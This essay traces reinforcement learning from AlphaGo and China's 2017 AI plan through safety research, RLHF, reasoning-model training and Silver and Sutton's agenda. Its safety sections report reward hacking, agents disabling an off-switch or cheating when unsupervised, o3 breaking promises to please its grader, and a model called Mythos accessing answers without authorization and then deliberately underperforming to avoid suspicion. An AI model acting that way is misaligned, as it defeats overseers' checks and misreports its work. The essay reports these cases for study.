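More direct evidence comes from two professors who had advised the government on AI. According to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, they told The New York Times, which did not name them, that the Go defeats had played a role. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) repeats the Times' Sputnik comparison, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports that the authorities blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat. Officials evidently considered the match sensitive, but that does not connect it to the plan. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) concludes more cautiously that AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol "catalyzed in part" the decision to write a plan.

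The Ke Jie match came too late to have prompted the plan. The State Council dated the plan July 8, six weeks after the last game, and it covers subjects ranging from chips and farming to courts and military uses. The 2016 match is more likely to have prompted it, although planning had begun before then. In 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, called for large state investment in AI, and The Diplomat notes that the eventual plan resembled his proposal. In July of that year the State Council included AI in its "Internet Plus" guidance on bringing the internet into other industries.

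In May 2016, officials followed this guidance with a three-year AI programme, *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*, which aimed for a market of around 100 billion yuan by 2018 and for computing clusters that could support very large-scale deep learning. This was two months after the Seoul match, so AlphaGo could have influenced the programme's details but not the decision to have an AI policy. The State Council cited the programme in its 2017 plan as part of China's existing foundation.

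New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that Chinese technology firms had invested heavily in AI well before the state set targets. Bequelin's *Shooting the Suns* (2026) places China's AI policy in a much longer history of using science to build the state. AlphaGo probably made AI more urgent and helped AI's supporters get the attention of senior leaders, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that it caused China to adopt a national AI policy.

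### What the plan funded

The State Council did not mention AlphaGo or Go in the plan. The plan's only reference to games is to educational ones that teach children programming.

The Chinese State Council's plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), lists RL once, among learning theories that deserve research, alongside small-sample learning, unsupervised learning and several others. Readers of the English version could easily miss it, because DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls it "deep intensive learning". The Chinese term is the standard one for deep reinforcement learning. The plan also supported research on self-driving vehicles and robots, which might well use RL, but the State Council did not specify a method for it.

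China's State Council gave more attention to unsupervised learning than to reinforcement learning. It named unsupervised learning as a difficult problem on which China should seek a breakthrough, and wanted data-driven models "with natural language understanding at the core". Under the heading of big data, it also called for mathematical models and theories of data-driven general AI. These priorities were closer to LeCun's than to DeepMind's.

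China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan includes all five research directions proposed in a 2016 article by Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* proposed research on big data, collective intelligence over the internet, combining text with images and sound, cooperation between people and machines, and autonomous systems. Pan later headed the plan's 27-member advisory committee, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*.

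Pan discussed AlphaGo as an example of turning big data into knowledge. This was a reasonable reading in 2016, when the program still learned from human games, but DeepMind soon drew nearly the opposite lesson with AlphaGo Zero. Pan also thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years.

### Conviction or publicity

None of these organizations publicly adopted the sufficiency claim. Maluuba shared DeepMind's goal but expected to reach it through language. Project Malmo fitted the order claim, but Microsoft did not organize its research around it. Tencent and Facebook copied individual DeepMind programs, and Microsoft used DeepMind as the benchmark when it announced its purchase of Bonsai. All three companies had other work that mattered more to them, so they could try RL on games cheaply and drop it without changing their main plans.

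Publicity explains much of the interest in Go, but some companies had practical uses for RL. Bonsai's customers wanted better-tuned machines, and Tencent wanted to improve a game. They needed RL to work on one task, which it sometimes did, and had no reason to care whether it would lead to AGI.

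## Safety research designed for reward-maximising agents

Researchers who wanted to make AGI safe before anyone had built it had to guess what kind of system it would be. In 2016 and 2017, the best-known guesses resembled the agents DeepMind and OpenAI were building, which learned from reward. This was partly because some of the same people worked on both. John Schulman of OpenAI co-wrote the main research agenda of 2016, and Shane Legg co-wrote DeepMind's safety tests of 2017.

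### The cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted to move the discussion from superintelligence towards accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designer did not intend. They described five problems that researchers could start experimenting on, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do | What went wrong |
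|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is quicker | The reward ignores the vase |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | The reward has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers | Nobody has time to check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Learning by trial includes dangerous trials |
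| Distributional shift | Use factory chemicals in an office | The office differs from the training environment |

If a robot's reward covers only one aspect of a room, the robot is indifferent to the rest and will do a lot of damage if that increases its reward even slightly. The designer can add a penalty for breaking a vase, but can't list everything else that might break. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the world. One version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. Another version penalizes the robot's influence, measured by how much information its actions could convey to its surroundings. This measure can understate harm, because the ability to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit.

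Amodei and colleagues listed the growing promise of RL first among their reasons for doing this work, and wrote that some of the problems "only make sense in the context of RL". They acknowledged that other kinds of AI were possible and expected similar issues in them, but thought that systems that only give people recommendations had relatively little potential for harm.

### Nine small grids

The following year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned several of these problems into simple games, chosen with AGI in mind. In each of the nine games, an agent moves around a grid of at most ten squares by ten. It typically loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers actually wanted.

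In one grid, a box blocks the way, and the quickest route pushes it down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the games, reports that this route earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 on the hidden score, while a detour that pushes the box sideways earns 43 on both. In another grid, a shortcut carries a 30-point penalty only when a supervisor is present. Without the supervisor, the shortcut earns 47 in visible reward and 17 on the hidden score, while the longer route earns 41 on both.

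Leike and colleagues trained two deep RL agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the games. Both agents trapped the box and took the shortcut when the supervisor was away. In a game with an off-switch, A2C learned to press a button that disabled the switch, while Rainbow ignored the button, as theory predicted for its kind of learning. Both agents did badly even in some games where the two scores were the same. For example, when a lava lake moved by one square after training, they sometimes ran into it.

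Leike and colleagues defended judging an agent by a score it can't see, which may seem unfair, by arguing that designers will specify faulty rewards in practice. They pointed out that an agent has an incentive to avoid the lava, because falling in reduces its reward, but no incentive to correct a faulty reward. They concluded that faulty rewards probably deserved more attention from safety researchers.

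### The boat that never finished

The standard example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's work on Universe. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

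Suppose, for illustration, that each target is worth 10 points, and a full race takes 100 seconds and passes 30 targets. Racing earns 300 points. If a circle takes five seconds and hits three targets, circling for 100 seconds earns 600. A 200-point bonus for finishing would raise the racing total only to 500, so the agent would still do better by circling.

DeepMind (2020) described the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal, and noted that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward could give the boat one point for each per cent of the course it advanced and take one away for each per cent it went back. Leaving discounting aside, any circle that returned to its starting point would earn zero. This works because the designer knows the aim is to get round the course, but nobody can write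 a similar measure of progress for "keep the office pleasant".

*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves that if an agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones, a stand-in for the true reward is safe from hacking only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant. Otherwise, some change in behaviour will raise the stand-in reward while lowering the true one. An agent may never find that change, but more capable agents are more likely to.

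### A reward learned from comparisons

OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, it published a way to provide that feedback, developed jointly with DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-written reward with a second neural network, the reward model, which learns to predict what people prefer. Three processes run at the same time:

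1. The agent acts, and an ordinary RL algorithm trains it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model learns from all the choices so far.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number and adds them up. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

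e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is about 73%. If the person picks B, training lowers A's total and raises B's. The formula is closely related to the one for Elo ratings in chess, which turns a difference in points into a probability of winning.

The best-known result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Meanwhile, the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip. In the driving game Enduro, people gave the agent credit for any progress towards passing other cars, and it did better than an agent trained with the same kind of RL algorithm on the game's real score.

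The reward model can have loopholes too. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. People therefore have to keep judging as the agent changes. They can also be fooled. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI fixed this case by adding lines to the picture that helped the judges see depth.

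The method had its greatest success with language models. In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked answers instead of video clips, a reward model learned from the rankings, and PPO trained the language model to earn a higher predicted reward. A penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour, much as AlphaStar's training penalised it for departing from human play. Other companies adopted the technique for their own chat models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety researchers had developed it for agents that learn from scratch, but it worked especially well on a network that had already been trained on much of the internet and mainly needed to learn which of its many possible answers people wanted.

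### The "Simulators" critique

By 2022, some writers thought that safety research had prepared for the wrong kind of system. In the essay *Simulators*, published that year, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that researchers had thought hard about where RL would lead if taken to its limit, but surprisingly little about where self-supervised learning would. GPT-3 was trained with self-supervised learning, and janus did not think that words like "agent" described it well.

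The boat's actions determine which targets it can hit next, so training favours actions that lead to more reward later. A language model in pretraining predicts the next token of an existing text. Its prediction can't change the rest of the text, so training gives it no incentive to steer events, only to predict accurately. If the text records a chess game between beginners, the best prediction may be a blunder that a program trained to win at chess would avoid.

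On this view, a language model is a simulator that can produce many different characters. Some characters may have goals, and some may be dangerous, but their goals are not the model's own, since it will continue a swindler's writing as readily as an honest person's. It therefore makes little sense to ask what reward the model is maximizing, and it is more useful to ask which character a given prompt will produce.

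This described GPT-3 well as it came out of pretraining, and it exposes a gap in the earlier work, since none of the five problems of 2016 concerned a system that could imitate almost anyone. But the argument depends on how the model was trained, so it weakens once developers add RL. A chat model's answers do affect its reward, and a model that works as an agent takes many actions before a grader scores the result.

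The older picture is also inaccurate for RL agents themselves, which can learn behaviour that earns a lot of reward without having any concept of reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the boat to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking. The boat hacked its reward by earning points in a way its designers did not intend, but it was not reward-seeking, because it did not reason about what earns reward and act on that reasoning. A model can also be reward-seeking without hacking, for example if it decides not to cheat on a test only because it expects a grader to notice.

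### Models that side with their grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks its grader's approval behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards task completion at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies' behaviour differs in line with what each learned about the grader.

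Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
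|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also tended to grow on harmless questions of coding style when the documents put the grader in conflict with users or developers. It stayed fairly flat when the documents put two other authorities in conflict, so the model had not just become more obedient in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the work, describes a separate example in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

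The o3 result is strong evidence that RL can make a language model more reward-seeking, but not that it always does. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a training-course project and tested a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or on how developers train it.

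Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all on one task, a trick that works only on that task has 10,000 chances to be strengthened, and so does a habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the laboratory spreads the attempts evenly over 100 tasks, each task's own trick has 100 chances, but the habit still has 10,000 because it can be used on every task.

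*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training environments are varied enough. This is a problem for the order claim, which relies on widening agents' environments. Variety helped agents generalize in CoinRun and XLand, but it may also help a model generalize the habit of pleasing its grader.

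What a model learns before RL still affects its behaviour afterwards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RL, is a useful guide to its behaviour after RL, although RL can greatly change how common each behaviour is. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows that the solution RL reaches can depend on the strategies the model tries first. Janus was therefore right that pretraining deserved study in its own right, but the characters a model can imitate are only the starting point for RL.

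### Which problems lasted

Reward hacking has remained the most relevant of the five problems of 2016. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos got unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This behaviour is harder to detect than the boat's, which its designers could spot by watching for a minute, because Mythos took account of what an inspector might notice.

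Of the nine games, the grid with the absent supervisor now seems the most relevant to current models. It seemed artificial in 2017 because its designers told the agent directly whether anyone was watching. Models can now often infer this without being told, and one that is honest only because it expects a grader to reward honesty may stop being honest when it expects nobody to check. Scalable oversight also remains relevant, because RLHF depends on the quality of human judgements, and people find long or technical answers harder to judge than simulated backflips.

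The original work on side effects and safe exploration has held up less well. Much of the difficulty was that an RL agent starts without the information that vases are fragile or sockets are dangerous. A language model's training text covers both, so developers have less need to define "impact" mathematically or to have the agent discover every hazard by trial. The model may still break the vase if that earns more reward, but the problem is then the reward used in training rather than a lack of information.

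DeepMind's researchers also left out some problems that became important because they didn't suit gridworlds. One was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, which was hard to turn into a small game. When a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one give the same answers, looking inside them is one of the few ways to tell them apart. Anthropic has begun to do this during training. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the RL episodes it sampled.

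## Whether reinforcement learning on language models bears the belief out

Pretraining on text gave RL a starting point good enough to earn some rewards, which OpenAI's Universe agents had lacked. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose with more RL training and with more reasoning per question, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced in Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026).

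OpenAI kept most of the method to itself. Four months later the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described a similar one in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### Rewards that a program can check

Researchers call the technique reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program decides whether an answer is right, so nobody has to compare answers by hand. In mathematics it checks the final result against the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, starting from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Training repeats four steps:

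1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its own reasoning.
2. The program rewards each correct answer. A second reward, for keeping the reasoning and the answer in their proper places, is left out of the example below.
3. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.
4. Every token in the better-than-average answers becomes more probable, and every token in the others less probable. PPO's clipping limits the size of the change, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a recent version of itself.

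The comparison in the third step gives each answer an advantage:

A = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or 1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.58.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
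|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

The method replaces PPO's value function with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, which saves computing power. A rare correct answer has a large effect, but the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. This is an instance of the sparse-reward problem, and it explains why the method needs a model that is already fairly good.

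During training, the average score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human contestant. The model's responses also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct final answers and the required format.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, but R1-Zero, despite the similar name, started with a model that had learned from a vast amount of human text and could already solve about one AIME problem in six. DeepSeek did leave out human examples of step-by-step reasoning, because it suspected that they would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. To fix this, DeepSeek brought back human guidance for the finished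 model, R1, with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and further training on general tasks.

### How much computing power goes into RL

R1-Zero's RL used much less compute than its pretraining. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining figure. RL also uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, assumes that RL runs at 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining at 15% to 35%. At the midpoints of those ranges, R1-Zero's RL would take less than 2% as many operations as its pretraining.

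RL's share then grew. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok-3 and Grok-4. By 2026 the coding company Cursor had used more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Cursor makes a specialized product, so its split may not be typical. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this figure includes RL, but RL's share can't be worked out from it.

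More RL compute brings diminishing returns when the model and the training questions stay the same. After experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = greatest possible gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 21% and has a ceiling of 61%, with M at 10,000 GPU-hours and B at 1, it reaches 41% after 10,000 hours, 51% after 30,000 and 57% after 90,000. The ceiling depends on the method as well as the model. One change in numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

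These curves describe one model trained on one set of questions, so they don't show that gains from RL would level off if its environments kept getting richer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues more generally that RL yields little improvement for the compute it uses. He estimates that matching the benefit of letting a model reason 100 times longer takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI says there is little data on RL scaling.

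### New abilities, or better use of old ones

A higher score after RL could mean that the model has learned to do something new, or that it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This score is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

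Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two test problems before RL. After RL, it has a 90% chance of solving one and no chance of solving the other. RL has raised its average score on a single attempt from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school arithmetic questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded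 that RL had mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. This is weaker evidence against RL than it seems, because the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained with RL.

Making success reliable is valuable in any case, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of 128 attempts is right. Success within a large enough number of attempts also proves little by itself, since a program that typed at random would eventually produce every proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeeded within a number of attempts that a laboratory could practically run.

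*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports their view with evidence from a much smaller model. It isolates 29 arithmetic problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved each of them within 64 attempts. Most of the gain from short training came from putting answers in the right format, though longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning.

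Reinforcement learning can sometimes widen the range of problems a model can solve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on other tasks, allowing up to 1,024 attempts. The range of problems it could solve usually shrank, but on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely managed, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

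Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies behind 3,840 answers. RL reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The base model may still use those strategies occasionally, since a strategy it uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

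### The chess experiment

It is hard to say what a language model could do before RL, because nobody can list everything it was trained on. Shen, Li and colleagues avoided this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) by using chess. They pretrained small models on human games, trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. Because chess programs can identify the best move in each position, the researchers could see how RL changed the model's choices.

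On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move that had started with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves on the hard puzzles, which helps to explain why scores with one attempt rose much more than scores with 16 attempts. After RL, the models searched a wider range of moves but no deeper, and they still had trouble with puzzles whose solutions were longer than five moves.

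A move that the model already plays 3% of the time is not strictly new, but a solution that needs four such moves in a row would appear about once in 1.2 million attempts. If RL makes each of those moves likely, the model can solve a problem that was out of its reach in practice. Whether RL has "added" an ability in that case depends partly on how the word is defined.

Shen and colleagues also measured how the two stages of training work together. Over the range they tested, the score after RL fits

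score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

where L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen games, C is the RL compute and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, g. Models with a lower loss score higher, and g is larger for models that have seen more pretraining data. Good pretraining therefore raises the score and also makes RL work faster.

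Starting RL early on a weakly pretrained model was not worthwhile. As the total budget grew, however, the best share for RL also grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model trained on mathematics text showed the same link between pretraining and later gains. These models had at most a billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a large laboratory should divide its budget.

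*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the starting point. In its models with 8 billion parameters, even the simplest two-step reasoning without written working began to appear only after a trillion tokens of pretraining. It advises developers to include reasoning examples from early in pretraining, because a short later stage does not easily supply missing basic skills.

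### Karpathy's objection

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy compared learning from outcomes to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may write thousands of words of reasoning and receive a single score for the final answer, which training then applies to every word. If the model makes mistakes, notices them and reaches the right answer, the mistakes become more probable along with everything else. A person would review the work and decide which parts had helped.

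The training figures for R1-Zero support his view. DeepSeek trained the model on 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps. An answer could run to 65,536 tokens, but its right-or-wrong verdict carried at most one bit, so all the verdicts together came to at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. It seems much more likely that so little information changed which of its existing habits the model used than that it taught the model mathematics.

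But a system can still learn something new when each attempt gives it only a few bits of information. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess with rewards only for the results of games. It was helped by a search that gave it a training target for every move, whereas R1-Zero had no comparable help.

A developer could use another model to grade each step of the reasoning, but Karpathy worries that the trained model will find nonsense that the grader scores highly. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks for the same reason, and used them for general tasks only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. Karpathy still thinks RL is better than what came before it, since imitation alone cannot find a solution that nobody has demonstrated.

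### Prediction or reward

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic published data on the relative importance of the two stages. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that modern AI methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He proposed using pretraining loss to compare companies' progress and to set shared safety limits.

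Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered that pretraining loss does not reflect the RL stage. Kaplan's examples use an Anthropic index that combines many tests of ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The scores of OpenAI's models differ even more. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to RL.

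OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 did, yet it scored only 137. On this index, RL and the other late stages of training had improved GPT-4o's successors more than a much larger pretraining run had improved GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis goes further, saying that OpenAI's flagship models improved for 18 months through these later stages alone, on the same base model.

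However, the scores don't isolate the effect of RL. Part of o3's advantage comes from the extra computation it uses to reason at length before answering. Anthropic also ran the tests under differing conditions.

Progress in pretraining has since sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at a loss of about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. Anyone who concluded from o3 that RL now accounted for nearly all progress would have been wrong within a year.

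### Learning from experience alone

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known supporters of RL, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that this approach still relies too much on people. They say human data is running out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics and science, because models have already been trained on the best of it and it doesn't contain much of what remains to be discovered. They also argue that a model that learns to reason as people do will inherit their errors. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's mechanics. To overturn a theory, a model would have to make predictions, test them and learn from the results.

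Silver and Sutton want agents that differ from chatbots in four ways. They would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting years rather than from separate conversations. They would act on the world through software and instruments as well as words. Their rewards would come from measurable consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of a plan. They would plan around the consequences of their actions, and their reasoning need not resemble human thought.

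The essay is more moderate than the sufficiency claim. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more. Silver and Sutton expect experience to outweigh human data, but a system can still start from human data. They also expect users to help decide which measurements count as a reward, and a badly chosen measurement would lead to reward hacking.

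Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which aims to reach superintelligence by learning without human data. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, a European record for a first round, according to 中财网's *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, says the company plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Four of the six new co-founders came from DeepMind, including people who had worked on AlphaStar, which did badly without human games.

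Ineffable Intelligence calls the agents it wants to build "superlearners" (Adshead (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Its June deal with Google gave it access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Adshead (2026); Stanciuc (2026), *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). The company's announcements in 2026 concerned money, staff and chips, so the size of its funding reflects investors' confidence in Silver and is weak evidence of whether the method works.

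Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows for as long as it runs. This argument counts against training an agent fully in simulated games and then releasing it, which was roughly the plan at OpenAI and DeepMind. Sutton also thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

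A neural network tends to lose old skills as it learns new ones, which is a problem for an agent that never stops learning. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of the network. He and his colleagues had published the method in *Nature* in 2024 to address a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. They tested it on image recognition and simulated robots, which are much narrower tasks than a general agent would face.

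Pretrained models with RL have a much stronger record so far. In about two years, they have gone from solving contest problems to producing groundbreaking mathematics. According to Digital Applied, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have used AI to find flaws in the encryption that protects the internet. The comparison is uneven because these two companies have spent far more money over far more years than Ineffable or Oak Lab, but neither newcomer has yet shown an agent that learns a broad range of useful skills from nothing.

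### What happens to the three claims

GPT-4.5 and o3 offer an unusual test of the definition claim, because two ways of measuring intelligence rank them in opposite order. GPT-4.5 is more intelligent if systems are judged by how well they predict text, as Mahoney proposed, but o3 is more intelligent under Legg and Hutter's informal definition. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 and went on building reasoning models, so it preferred the system that got more done. No experiment can prove a definition, but Legg and Hutter's has been a good description of what developers and their customers want. This does not show that reward produces the ability, since Pachocki can accept their definition and still credit prediction as the source.

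These experiments have given the sufficiency claim little support. Every language model in them began RL with knowledge from human data, so they don't test whether reward could have supplied that knowledge. Shen and colleagues call learning from experience alone "not yet practical" for reasoning in language, because the rewards would be too sparse. R1-Zero supports a narrower claim, that a model with broad knowledge can improve its reasoning a great deal without human examples of reasoning. The success of language models cannot refute the sufficiency claim, because that claim is not about whether they have to come first. Ineffable Intelligence is attempting the direct test, and a general agent trained from scratch would be strong evidence for the claim even if it arrived late.

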